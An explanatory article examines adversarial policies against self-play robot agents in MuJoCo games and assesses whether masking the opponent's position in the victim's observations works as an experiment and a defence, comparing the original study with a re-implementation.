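# Masking the opponent's position as a defence against adversarial policies

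## The games, the attack and the mask

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained to make one particular opponent lose. In reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards, a policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into what it does next. A normal player gets better at the game by training against a range of opponents, whereas an adversarial policy trains against one unchanging network and can win by exploiting anything that network does badly.

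Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversarial opponents for games between simulated robots. In two of the games, these opponents never stood up but still won most of their matches. The researchers then hid the adversary from its victim by feeding the victim's network a fixed value in place of the opponent's position. In the clearest case, the victim went from losing 86% of its matches against the adversary to winning 99%, but it lost more often to ordinary opponents. Masking is both an experiment on how the attack works and a possible defence, and its success as an experiment does not show that it is a good defence. Judging it in either role depends on the game, what the robots could observe and exactly what the mask replaces.

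The victim is the trained agent under attack. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during the attack. The adversary is an opponent trained only to beat that victim. A normal opponent comes from the same training process as the victim.

### Four games between simulated robots

The games come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), a paper based on work done at OpenAI. They run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and each player's body is either a humanoid with 17 motor-driven joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight.

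In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins if it doesn't. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout in which the kicker, goalie and ball start from random positions. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts; otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed within 3 units of the goal. The victims in these two games are the runner and the kicker. Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, where a player wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between ants.

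Those are the rules Gleave and colleagues used, and they differ from the original ones in two ways that matter for an opponent that lies on the floor. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 points only if it was still standing when the runner failed, whereas under the later rule a fallen blocker scores a full win. The normal blocker therefore learned to stay upright to earn those points, an incentive the adversary never had. The runner's incentives did not change, since it lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to cross, whether or not the blocker was standing. In sumo, the original rules declared a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the player that fell, so that an attack could succeed without contact. The victim's incentives again stayed much the same, because in the original game each player lost as many points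 for a draw as for a defeat.

At every time step, each agent receives a list of numbers called its observation. Gleave and colleagues say this contains the position, velocity and contact forces of the agent's own joints, and the positions but not the velocities of the opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues list further data. Humanoids also receive data on their own inertia and motor forces, sumo players receive the time remaining and both players' distances from the edge of the ring, and players in the penalty game receive the ball's location relative to themselves and to the goal.

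The opponent takes up a small part of the list, 24 numbers if it is a humanoid and 15 if it is an ant. These counts fit the way MuJoCo stores a free-moving body, with three coordinates, four numbers for orientation and one angle for each driven joint. The Farama Foundation maintains a current single-robot version of the humanoid, and its documentation lists 348 numbers for the robot's own body. The older games had a somewhat different layout, but if their own-body part was of similar size, a humanoid opponent controlled roughly one in fifteen of the numbers its victim received.

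### How the victims learned to play

These robots learned to tackle and dodge through self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past versions of itself or, in games with two different roles, of its paired opponent. As both sides improve, each keeps facing an opponent about as skilled as itself.

Two adjustments made this work. A robot that moves at random almost never scores a goal, so rewarding only wins gives it nothing to learn from at first. Bansal and colleagues began by rewarding basic skills such as standing and moving forward at every step, then phased this reward out over the first 10 to 15% of training until only the match result counted. They also picked each training opponent at random from older versions of the rival, because an agent that always faced the newest version tended to fall behind early and never recover. In humanoid sumo, agents trained against opponents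 from the more recent half of the training history won 63% of their matches against agents trained with other settings, compared with 25% for agents trained only against the latest opponent.

The victims trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The runner and blocker are feed-forward networks, which react only to the current observation. The kickers, goalies and wrestlers are LSTMs, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Bansal and colleagues chose LSTMs for those games after feed-forward networks had done poorly in them. The networks became targets because OpenAI published them after training. The release contains one pair of players for You Shall Not Pass, three pairs for Kick and Defend, three wrestlers for Sumo Humans and four for Sumo Ants.

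Such agents could be expected to be hard to exploit. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that self-play is a popular way to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that had reached one would have no weakness for an adversary to exploit. But an early sign of trouble appeared in OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a short account of the project for general readers, which describes agents whose policies fitted particular opponents so closely that they failed against new ones. The remedy was a more varied pool of opponents, though these all came from the same kind of training.

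The victims are networks from 2017, attacked in 2019, and are small by later standards. In slides for a talk also titled *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues list further limits: the experiments cover a single suite of games, every victim came from self-play, and an adversary's actions affect the victim's observations in a fairly simple way, since moving a joint changes the number for that joint's position.

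### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered the agents' observations directly, for instance by adding faint noise to the images they received. Few real attackers have that access. A hostile driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by swerving in front of it, but cannot edit the image itself. Gleave and colleagues limited their attacker in the same way, letting it control only one body in a shared world.

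The formal setting is a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends only on the current state and both players' current actions. A transition function T(s, a_α, a_v) gives the probabilities of the possible next states, where *s* is the current state, a_α is the adversary's action and a_v is the victim's. Each player has its own reward function. In general, such a game is hard to learn because each player's opponent is changing too.

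Freezing the victim removes the difficulty. Its policy π_v now responds to a given state with fixed probabilities, exactly as gravity and friction do, so the attacker can treat the victim as one more part of the physics. The adversary's own transition and reward functions are

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_v, s′)

where the victim's action a_v is drawn from π_v(· | s) and s′ is the state that follows. The victim's action appears on the right of each equation and has gone from the left, where the only choice remaining is the adversary's. (If the victim is an LSTM, the state has to include the contents of its memory as well.) What is left is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The attacker looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

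R′_α(step 0) + γ · R′_α(step 1) + γ² · R′_α(step 2) + …

as large as possible, with the discount γ set to 0.99 so that earlier rewards weigh a little more than later ones.

In code, the change is a thin wrapper around the game. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a later re-implementation of the experiment, includes a wrapper that gets the frozen victim's action at each step, passes it to the simulator with the attacker's action, and returns only the attacker's observation and reward.

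The attacker can watch the victim's actions for as many practice games as it likes, but it never sees the victim's weights or internal activity. Even an attacker that knows the simulator's physics perfectly therefore has to learn by playing, because the game's dynamics also depend on the victim, whose behaviour it cannot write down. Gleave and colleagues give two reasons for allowing unlimited practice against a frozen victim. Developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults, and an attacker could buy a copy of a consumer product such as a self-driving car and reset it as often as needed.

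They trained the adversary with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that had also trained the victims. PPO plays a batch of games, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the network. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It received no separate reward for blocking, kicking, standing up or confusing its victim, so if it wins by causing confusion, it learned to do so without being directly rewarded for it.

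Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the least-trained victim received, and lasted about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and used the best one in the main comparison, which had 1,000 matches per pairing. As baselines, they also tested a policy that moves at random and one that applies no force, so its body drops.

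### What the mask replaces

An opponent can affect a victim physically, by pushing it, tripping it or standing in its way, or through what the victim observes. The positions of the opponent's limbs are inputs to the victim's network, so they help determine the victim's next move. A robot that wins from the floor without touching the victim appears to be influencing it through its observations, but how a match looks in a physics simulation is weak evidence. The mask is meant to remove this influence while still allowing the opponent to affect the victim physically.

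The masked victim is the same network as the victim, with the same weights and no further training, but the entries for the opponent's position in its observation hold a constant that corresponds to a typical starting position. Gleave describes this as passing a doctored observation to the original policy. The network receives the same starting position however the opponent moves.

To see the effect, suppose a toy runner observes eight numbers, and one output of its network, the command to a hip motor, is a weighted sum of them. The real networks are nonlinear and far larger, and all values here are invented. Suppose also that the blocker has dropped to the floor in a strange pose.

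| Entry | Weight | Observed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own torso height | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Own forward speed | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Own knee angle | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Own foot contact force | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opponent's distance | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Opponent's torso height | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Opponent's hip angle | −0.4 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Opponent's knee angle | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

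The runner's own body contributes 0.36 to the command in both columns. Without the mask, the blocker's pose adds 0.93, for a total of 1.29. With the mask, the constant starting pose adds 0.14, for a total of 0.50. If 0.50 is about right for a running stride, the unmasked runner kicks its leg much too hard, even though nobody has touched it. The mask prevents this without changing any weights. However, the masked runner also receives the same 0.14 when a competent blocker steps into its path and raises an arm, when an unmasked runner would duck.

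The masked runner still responds to contact, because it still observes its own body. If the blocker grabs the runner's leg, so that its speed drops from 2.1 to 0.3 and the contact force rises from 0.9 to 3.0, the command changes from 0.50 to 0.53. A masked kicker likewise still observes the ball.

Filling the entries with zeros would have been simpler, and Bansal and colleagues had done something similar for another purpose. They put zeros in parts of a sumo wrestler's opponent observation and left it alone in a simulated wind. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk, so a wrestler's network can keep its balance for some time with those entries set to zero. A starting position has the advantage that the network received those values in every training match. But the values are odd late in a match, when the runner has crossed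 half the field and the entries still show the blocker at its start. Researchers also disagree about what should be held constant when the entries measure the opponent's position relative to the victim.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary against the unmasked victim, then tested it, without further training, against the masked one. This comparison is right for an experiment on how that adversary wins, because only the victim's view of its opponent changes. A defence also has to be tested against a harder opponent, an adaptive adversary trained from the start against the masked victim.

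## You Shall Not Pass: a runner that cannot see the blocker

Of the four games, You Shall Not Pass is the easiest to interpret. It has no ball and no ring, and no match ends in a draw, because the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to cross the line. Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 matches for each pairing of a runner with a blocker. The runner's win rates were:

| Runner | Against the adversary | Against the normal blocker |
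|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14% | 52% |
| Masked | 99% | 22% |

Being able to see its opponent cost the runner 85 percentage points against the adversary and gained it 30 points against the normal blocker.

The paper gives the normal blocker's win rate against the normal runner as 47% in one passage and 48% in another, and the adversary's as 86% or 87%. Gleave and colleagues also use both figures for the normal blocker in their slides. These differences don't matter, because over 1,000 matches chance alone can move a win rate near 50% by about three points either way. The mask moved the runner's win rates by at least ten times as much.

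The re-implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same pattern with a newly trained adversary. The normal runner won 30.1% of its matches against this weaker adversary, while the masked runner won 99.4%. Against the normal blocker, the mask cut the runner's win rate from 48.9% to 25.1% according to the results table, or from 50.9% to 19.3% according to the text. Either drop is close to the original one. However, the pattern has been tested with two adversaries but only one runner, because OpenAI released only one. A runner trained from a different random starting point might depend more or less on seeing the blocker.

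### A blocker that lies on the floor

The adversary falls to the ground and keeps moving its contorted limbs, and the runner falls over. The adversary wins nearly twice as many matches as the normal blocker.

The adversary does not seem to be an improved version of a normal blocker. Gleave told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the team had also tried starting the attack from normal opponents instead of from random weights. Those opponents already won many of their matches, but the extra training did not make them any better. The adversaries that started from random weights found a way of winning that the normal opponents did not find.

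According to the paper, the adversary makes the runner fall "without ever touching it", and Gleave repeats this in his own account of the work. The re-implementation similarly describes its adversary as winning without obstructing the runner. These descriptions come from watching the robots play. The simulator computes contact forces at every step, so counting the matches in which the two bodies touched would be easy and would provide stronger evidence.

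### What the mask proves

The masked runner faces the same adversary, which is still on the field and can still physically block it. Masking removes only the runner's view of the adversary, yet the runner's losses fall from 86% of matches to 1%, so the attack requires the runner to see the adversary.

The same result shows that the adversary's physical presence is not enough to beat this runner. In the re-implementation, the masked runner won 98.8% of its matches against a blocker that moved at random and the same share against a lifeless one that applied no force to its joints. The adversary obstructs the masked runner no more than the lifeless blocker does, but this is true only of an adversary that never learned to obstruct anyone. The normal blocker stops the masked runner in 78% of matches, and adversaries trained later against a hardened runner learned to trip it.

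Gleave and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the adversary wins through what the runner sees and not by physical interference. The masking result alone cannot establish this. Suppose the sight of the adversary made the runner lurch forward and then stumble over the adversary's legs. A masked runner would not lurch, so it would win nearly every match, as the real masked runner did (99%), but the unmasked runner's fall would still have depended on the legs.

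A complete experiment would vary two things separately, whether the runner sees the adversary's movements and whether the adversary's body is in the way. The published results fill half of the resulting table:

| Runner's win rate | Body on the field | No body on the field |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the adversary move | 14% | Unknown |
| Runner sees a fixed starting position | 99% | Unknown, presumably about 99% |

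The unknown result in the bottom row hardly matters, because a runner that wins 99% of its matches with the blocker's body present could hardly do better without it. The missing result in the top row would show whether seeing the blocker is enough to make the runner lose, as well as necessary.

### An opponent with no body

One way to run the missing test would be to switch off collisions between the two robots, which MuJoCo allows. The runner would still see the adversary but could pass through it. If the runner still won about 14% of its matches, seeing the adversary would be enough to defeat it. If it won 50%, contact must have helped cause many of its falls.

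A simpler version would feed the runner a recording of the adversary's movements from earlier matches. This might underestimate the attack, because a live adversary observes the runner and can respond to it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained adversaries for the same four games using a second network that learned to imitate the victim and predict its actions. These adversaries won or tied significantly more often than those trained by earlier methods. If predicting the victim's actions helps, the attack may depend partly on timing, and the timing in a recording would be wrong as soon as the runner did anything new.

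Nobody appears to have published either test for You Shall Not Pass, but we can get much of the answer from matches already played. In this game, one robot's body can change the other's motion only by touching it. If the robots never touch during a match, the match would unfold identically with collisions between them switched off, given the same random draws. Every match the adversary wins without contact therefore also counts as a result for the missing test with collisions off. If Gleave and colleagues are right that the adversary never touches the runner, then the sight of the adversary is enough to make the runner lose. A contact count would be very useful because this conclusion depends on the absence of contact.

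The closest published experiment uses a much simpler task. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) placed a simulated robot and a simulated human on opposite sides of a road that neither could cross. The robot had to put two boxes on a cart. It earned one point for picking up a box and two for placing it, up to 6 in total, and lost 0.005 points per time step. It observed the positions of the boxes, the cart and both agents, and how many boxes each agent held. The human could not get in the robot's way, so the human's position was irrelevant to the task.

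Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random. They then fixed each robot's policy and trained three adversarial humans against it, rewarding them for lowering the robot's score. Next to the random human, every robot scored close to the maximum in all 30 test runs. Next to the adversaries, average scores fell by as much as 126%. A fall of more than 100% is possible because scores can go below zero, and a robot that does nothing for a full run of 500 steps loses 2.5 points. Usually, the human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. In one run, the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

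In this task, seeing the adversary was enough to make the robot fail, since the adversary had no other way to affect it. This makes the same explanation more plausible for the runner but does not prove it, because the robots had learned under very different conditions. They had trained with a human that moved at random and seldom reached the edge of the map, so they had little experience of seeing one there. When Lim and Soh instead trained robots with a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered more of the map, the adversaries had almost no effect, and the robots' average scores stayed between 5.27 and 5.60. A gap in experience therefore seems to explain most of the robots' failures, but the runner's failures are harder to explain this way.

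### Other strange opponents are harmless

The runner may have lost because it had never seen an opponent lying on the floor. In self-play, the blocker earned points for staying upright, so the runner would have had little practice against one that stayed down. A person might also hesitate if an opponent suddenly collapsed.

Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation with their two untrained opponents, the random one and the lifeless one. Both were as unlike a normal blocker as the adversary was, and Gleave told Filan that the random one looked fairly similar to the adversary. Yet each won less than 1% of its matches against the normal runner. In the re-implementation, the runner won 98.4% against the random blocker and 98.8% against the lifeless one. Both opponents also lay on the floor, so these results confirm that the runner can deal with a fallen blocker as a physical obstacle while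 seeing it.

The same two baselines won less than 1% of their matches in sumo, but between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend. A goalie wins if the kicker fails to score, so some of those wins may come from the kicker's own misses. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner beats an inert opponent at least 98% of the time, so it seldom loses by falling over on its own.

Unfamiliarity could still be part of the explanation, because the untrained opponents produce only some of the possible strange positions. They do rule out the simple version, in which any sufficiently strange opponent would make the runner fall. Some strange positions do far more damage than others, and the adversary had 20 million time steps to find the most damaging ones.

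A simplified calculation shows how two equally strange poses can differ so much in their effect. Suppose that a command to one of the runner's motors is a weighted sum of its observations, and that moving any one of the 24 opponent numbers away from its usual value shifts the command by an amount *d*, up or down. If all 24 numbers change in random directions, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √24 × *d*, or roughly 5*d*. If an adversary chooses every direction so that the shifts add up, the total is 24*d*. Each number is equally far from normal in both cases, but the second pose shifts the command about five times as much. A real adversary has less freedom because, as Gleave pointed out to Filan, limbs cannot pass through each other in the simulator and joints have a limited range. The runner's real network is also not a simple sum. But the calculation explains why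 random flailing can leave the runner unaffected while trained flailing brings it down.

### Activity inside the runner's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the victims' networks. Each victim's policy network has two layers of 64 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and these neurons produce 128 numbers, called activations, at every time step. The researchers recorded the activations over 20,000 time steps against each opponent, then measured how unusual they were compared with normal play.

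They did this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of data as a collection of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. With 20 clouds, the probability density of a list of activations *x* is

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + … + w₂₀N(x; μ₂₀, Σ₂₀)

where N is the bell curve for one cloud, μ is that cloud's centre, Σ describes its shape, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The researchers fitted the clouds to activations from matches against one normal opponent. They then calculated the logarithm of p(x) for activations from other matches. A low value means that the network is in a state it rarely or never enters in normal play.

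The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent. To check the method, Gleave and colleagues held out some data from the original normal opponent and also tested other normal opponents. In most cases the other normal opponents produced activations nearly as likely as the held-out data, but in Sumo Humans their activations were as unlikely as those from the random opponent. You Shall Not Pass has only one published blocker, so they could not test a second normal opponent in that game. The re-implementation repeated the analysis and found that adversaries in most cases produced activations that were very unlikely under a model of normal play.

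The comparison with the random opponent matters most for explaining the attack. According to the paper, the random opponent's activations were only slightly more probable than the adversary's. If so, the two opponents pushed the runner's network about equally far from its normal states, and that distance cannot explain why the adversary won 86% of its matches and the random opponent less than 1%. Gleave remembered the result differently when he spoke to Filan. He described the random opponent's activations as much more likely than the adversary's, which would make unfamiliarity a more plausible explanation. The paper is probably more reliable, since Gleave also mentioned that a colleague had run these experiments.

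Gleave and colleagues also mapped the activations with t-SNE, a method that plots points in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to be close together. For one of the kickers, the points from matches against the adversary formed a separate group. They were more scattered than the points from matches against the random opponent, which were more scattered than those from normal play. The researchers tried eight t-SNE settings and kept the one that gave the clearest picture, so the maps are better treated as illustrations than as measurements.

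Unusual activations could be a result of falling as well as a cause. The network receives the position and speed of the runner's own body, so a runner that is toppling over will produce unusual activations whatever made it topple. Falling cannot be the whole reason, because the random opponent produced unusual activations without making the runner lose. Measuring only the steps before the runner lost its balance would show how unusual the activations already were.

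### A useful response pushed too far

Gleave told Filan his best guess was that the adversary exaggerates signals the victim had learned to use, though he added that nobody understood the mechanism well. During self-play, an agent picks up on anything in its opponent's posture that helps it win. For example, a goalie that leans to one side is likely to dive that way, so a kicker can learn to step and shoot the other way. This works well while goalies lean by normal amounts. But if an adversary bends into a position that makes the signal far stronger than it ever was in training, the kicker takes such a large step that it loses its balance.

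The toy runner's hip command in the previous section included the opponent's hip angle with a weight of −0.4. If a normal blocker's hip angle stays between −0.3 and 0.3, this moves the command by at most 0.12, enough for a small, useful sidestep. The adversary held its hip at −1.1, well outside that range, which moved the command by 0.44 and made the response harmful.

The four win rates fit this explanation. The masked runner does much worse against the normal blocker, so the runner must use what it sees of its opponent in ordinary play, and the adversary attacks through the same 24 numbers. Gleave and colleagues mention another sign: a runner retrained to resist the adversary lost somewhat more often to the normal blocker, as it might if it had stopped relying on signals that were helpful but easy to manipulate. The explanation also accounts for why the random opponent is harmless, since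 its limbs move in all directions and seldom combine to produce one strong signal.

Lim and Soh's robots suggest a different possibility, that training may not remove responses a policy doesn't need. The human's position was irrelevant to the robots' task, so the simplest solution would have been to give it no weight. But Lim and Soh measured the weights on the human's position during training and found that they never shrank to zero. An adversary could exploit the robots' responses to the human even though those responses had never been useful. The robots trained with the wider-ranging human also kept weights on its position, yet they resisted attack, so such weights are not dangerous in themselves. Lim and Soh guess that broader experience had taught those robots to respond correctly to the human wherever it went.

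The runner may have leftovers of the same kind. It might dodge a normal blocker by tracking the torso, but lose to the adversary because training never corrected its responses to the wrists and ankles. The published win rates are consistent with both this and Gleave's explanation, because the mask covers all 24 numbers at once. Masking a few numbers at a time could help distinguish the two. If hiding some of them stopped the adversary without making the runner any worse against the normal blocker, the attack would depend on responses the runner did not need. If hiding any set that stopped the adversary also made the runner lose more often to the normal blocker, Gleave's explanation would be more likely.

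## Penalty kicks and sumo: how the mask is built changes the result

The masked runner's 99% win rate comes from one network in one game. Gleave and colleagues also masked the kickers and wrestlers, but they gave those win rates only in a chart and wrote that "the trend is similar". A later re-implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports a similar result for the runner, but in the other three games its masked players won less often than the unmasked ones in 82 of 88 pairings.

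Most of this disagreement probably comes from the masks rather than the adversaries. The two teams seem to have filled the masked entries differently, and at least one of the resulting masks stopped the players from playing at all.

### A kicker that cannot see the goalie

The adversarial goalie falls down and thrashes on the ground. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues put its win rate against the median kicker at 93%, compared with 80% for a normal goalie. The attack added much less here than in You Shall Not Pass because the normal goalie already won most of its matches.

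Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, reran the original training code. Two videos in its *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* show the kicker hesitating in front of the fallen goalie. The kicker runs out of time, falls on its way to the ball or misses it about as often as it scores. The re-implementers similarly describe a kicker that seems to forget to kick.

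Weights & Biases suggests that the kicker may fail because it doesn't observe a goalie's usual side-to-side movement, and offers the same explanation for the runner's falls. The masking result counts against this explanation for the runner, because a masked runner observes a blocker that never moves and still wins almost every match against the adversary.

Gleave gave Filan a reason to expect masked kickers to do well too. A kicker that can't see the goalie can still kick in a random direction, and it will often score because the adversarial goalie isn't trying to block the ball. It should do badly against a normal goalie. By the same reasoning, a masked kicker should have little trouble with a lifeless goalie.

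### The lifeless goalie as a control

The re-implementers tested all three kickers against eight goalies. Each cell below gives a kicker's win rate in percent, first without the mask and then with it.

| Goalie | First kicker | Second kicker | Third kicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adversary | 38.4 → 37.5 | 31.7 → 19.7 | 17.9 → 43.4 |
| Second adversary | 35.7 → 4.6 | 33.0 → 2.3 | 16.8 → 58.8 |
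| Third adversary | 38.4 → 0.4 | 32.2 → 0.1 | 17.8 → 0.4 |
| First normal goalie | 58.1 → 4.2 | 33.3 → 0.6 | 38.8 → 41.2 |
| Second normal goalie | 57.7 → 0.5 | 33.4 → 27.5 | 37.6 → 19.5 |
| Third normal goalie | 57.7 → 2.0 | 35.4 → 2.0 | 39.0 → 32.5 |
| Random | 62.0 → 40.7 | 45.3 → 12.9 | 68.4 → 18.2 |
| Lifeless | 60.4 → 0.5 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 60.8 → 1.0 |

The bottom row matters most. The first kicker won 60.4% of its matches against the lifeless goalie when it could see the goalie, and 0.5% when it could not. The goalie behaved the same way in both tests, so the mask itself must have disabled the kicker. The runner, by contrast, beat a lifeless blocker 98.8% of the time with or without its mask.

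A lifeless opponent is therefore a good control for any mask. If a masked player cannot beat an opponent that does nothing, we cannot learn how an adversary wins from the player's losses to it. The re-implementation would have contradicted Gleave and colleagues if its masked kickers had beaten the lifeless goalie but still lost to the adversaries. The kickers could not beat the lifeless goalie, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the original claim about kickers.

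The two teams also started from different baselines. The re-implementers' unmasked kickers won between 33% and 58% of their matches against normal goalies, whereas according to the slides, the median kicker could have won at most 20%. Bui and colleagues found that the normal goalie won 28% of its matches. Because of this spread, which may come partly from testing different kickers or applying the rules differently, a masked win rate from one team cannot be compared with an unmasked one from another.

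### A goalie that retreats as the kicker advances

The re-implementers say their mask failed in some games because the observations in those games contain the opponent's position relative to the victim. If a mask holds a relative position constant, the opponent appears to move along with the victim.

In a made-up example, a kicker starts at position 0 on a line towards the goal, with the ball at 4 and the goalie at 8. The goalie's relative position is its position minus the kicker's, so it starts at 8 and should shrink as the kicker runs forward.

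| Kicker's position | Relative position of a goalie that stays in goal | Frozen relative position | Where the frozen value puts the goalie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

By the time the kicker reaches the ball, the frozen value describes a goalie standing 4 units behind the goal. The goalie seems to have backed away at exactly the kicker's speed, and if the kicker steps to one side to line up a shot, the goalie seems to step the same way. The kicker must rarely have seen this in training, since a goalie that strays so far from the goal loses. Similarly, a masked sumo wrestler that walks towards its opponent never seems to get any closer, and the opponent soon appears to be outside the ring.

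A mask could instead keep the imaginary goalie in one place in the arena. It would then have to update the relative position as the kicker moved, giving 8, 6 and 4, as in the second column. The kicker would observe a motionless goalie in the goal, which is much closer to what it observed in training.

According to the re-implementers, the original code did this. Gleave and colleagues describe the masked entries only as a "static value". The literal meaning is constant numbers, but the phrase could also describe an opponent standing still in the arena. The original code, which has been released, would settle the question, but the re-implementers do not quote the relevant lines.

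The re-implementers chose constant numbers because they considered the moving version implausible for a "black box" environment. Presumably they thought whoever builds the mask would need to know where the robots are. This objection seems weak for the kicker, which already receives the ball's location relative to itself and to the goal. Together these give its distance from the goal. In the example, the ball starts 4 units ahead of the kicker and 4 units short of the goal, so the goal is 8 units ahead. The mask could place an imaginary goalie there using only information the kicker already has.

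If the diagnosis is right, the damage came from very few numbers. Only three of a humanoid opponent's 24 entries, the ones for its location, have to change when the victim walks forward, so the two kinds of mask may differ in just three numbers. A designer could also leave the location unmasked and freeze the other 21 entries, so that the kicker would know where the goalie was but not what its limbs were doing. Neither team reports trying this.

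### The masked kickers fail unevenly

Relative positions can explain why the masked kickers did badly, but not why their results varied so much. The first masked kicker won 40.7% of its matches against the random goalie and 0.5% against the lifeless one. Neither goalie defends, and the kicker could not see what either was doing. A fallen body can stop a ball by accident, but this could hardly explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

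The masked kickers appeared far more sensitive to which of the three adversaries they faced, even though hiding the goalie should make them less sensitive. Without the mask, each kicker's win rates against the three differed by less than 3 points. With it, the first kicker's ranged from 0.4% to 37.5% and the third kicker's from 0.4% to 58.8%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a win rate of 0.1% implies at least several hundred matches.

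The frozen value may have differed from one pairing to the next. The re-implementers say they fixed the masked entries after placing the robots in the arena and kept them static throughout a "run", which could mean one match or a whole series. Players in Kick and Defend and sumo start from random positions. If the re-implementers drew one starting position per pairing and used it for every match, each cell of the table tested a different constant. Some constants might have let the kicker play almost normally, while others might have disabled it.

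This would also explain why the runner had no trouble. In You Shall Not Pass, the two robots start face to face, so the constant would hardly vary.

With the mask, the third kicker's win rate rose from 17.9% to 43.4% against the first adversary and from 16.8% to 58.8% against the second, the kind of improvement Gleave and colleagues describe. The kicker may have played those matches with a constant that suited it. But this explanation was proposed after the fact to account for the best results in a table, so it is weak evidence that a better mask would protect kickers. Repeating each pairing with many different constants would provide much stronger evidence.

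Memory could also be a cause, since the kickers and wrestlers have LSTMs and the runner does not. An LSTM's memory can hold the information that the goalie has kept its distance for the whole run-up, and a small error at each step could build up there. The runner differs in coordinates, starting positions and network type from the masked players that failed. The re-implementers attribute the failures to the coordinates but did not vary them separately. Running both kinds of mask on the same kicker against a lifeless goalie would be an easy way to check.

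### Text and tables that disagree

The re-implementers' written summary describes even worse results for their mask than their tables show. They conclude that masked players won less than 4% of their matches "against every model", but only 12 of the 88 masked win rates in the three games are that low, and none of the 40 in Sumo Ants are.

Their account of the attacks has similar problems. They say the adversarial goalie won 81% of its matches. That roughly fits the third kicker, who won 17.8% against its own adversary, but not the first kicker, who won 38.4%, even though the videos show the first agent for each game. In Sumo Humans, they say the first adversary won 70% of its matches, but the table has its victim winning 37.4%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same matches.

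The text and table may disagree because some figures come from an earlier training run. The difference is only a few points for the runner, where the effect is several times larger, so that conclusion still holds. But the discrepancies for the kickers and wrestlers are as large as some of the effects, so only the biggest differences, such as 60.4% against 0.5%, deserve much confidence.

### A wrestler has to find its opponent

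A runner can ignore a harmless blocker and a kicker can ignore a harmless goalie, but a wrestler has to bring its opponent down to win. The mask therefore removes information that the wrestler needs in every match, even when the opponent isn't attacking.

The adversary is more limited in sumo too. It loses if it falls over, so it cannot lie on the floor and contort its limbs. Instead, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In the videos from Weights & Biases, it leans back and flails its arms, and its opponent often topples backwards or leaves the ring before getting close.

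Gleave and colleagues found that this worked very well against the first victim, which lost 88% of its matches, usually by falling over as it tried to tackle the adversary. The adversaries won only 62% and 45% of their matches against the second and third victims, less often than normal wrestlers did. Bui and colleagues' adversary also learned to kneel, on both knees, and to dodge attacks.

A masking result in sumo would be hard to interpret even with a perfect mask. Suppose the first wrestler stopped losing once it could no longer see the adversary. Seeing the adversary's posture might have been distorting the wrestler's movements, as with the runner. But the wrestler might also have been losing partly because it tackled a low, stable opponent, in which case the mask helped by keeping it away.

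The re-implementers' masked wrestlers won less often against their own adversaries:

| Wrestler | Against its own adversary, without → with mask | Against a lifeless opponent, without → with mask |
|---|---|---|
| First | 37.4% → 16.8% | 11.9% → 9.8% |
| Second | 59.8% → 9.0% | 17.9% → 11.5% |
| Third | 28.7% → 17.7% | 18.5% → 17.7% |

A difference in scoring may explain why this result appears to contradict the original paper. Even wrestlers with full sight won less than a fifth of their matches against a lifeless opponent (right-hand column). A lifeless humanoid falls almost at once, so these wrestlers were probably drawing. The re-implementers may have kept Bansal and colleagues' original rule, which made a fall without contact a draw.

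The fall from 59.8% to 9.0% could mean that the masked wrestler lost more often or, if draws were common, that it drew more often. These are very different outcomes for a defence, but the re-implementers' table gives only the victims' wins. Gleave and colleagues charted wins, losses and ties separately.

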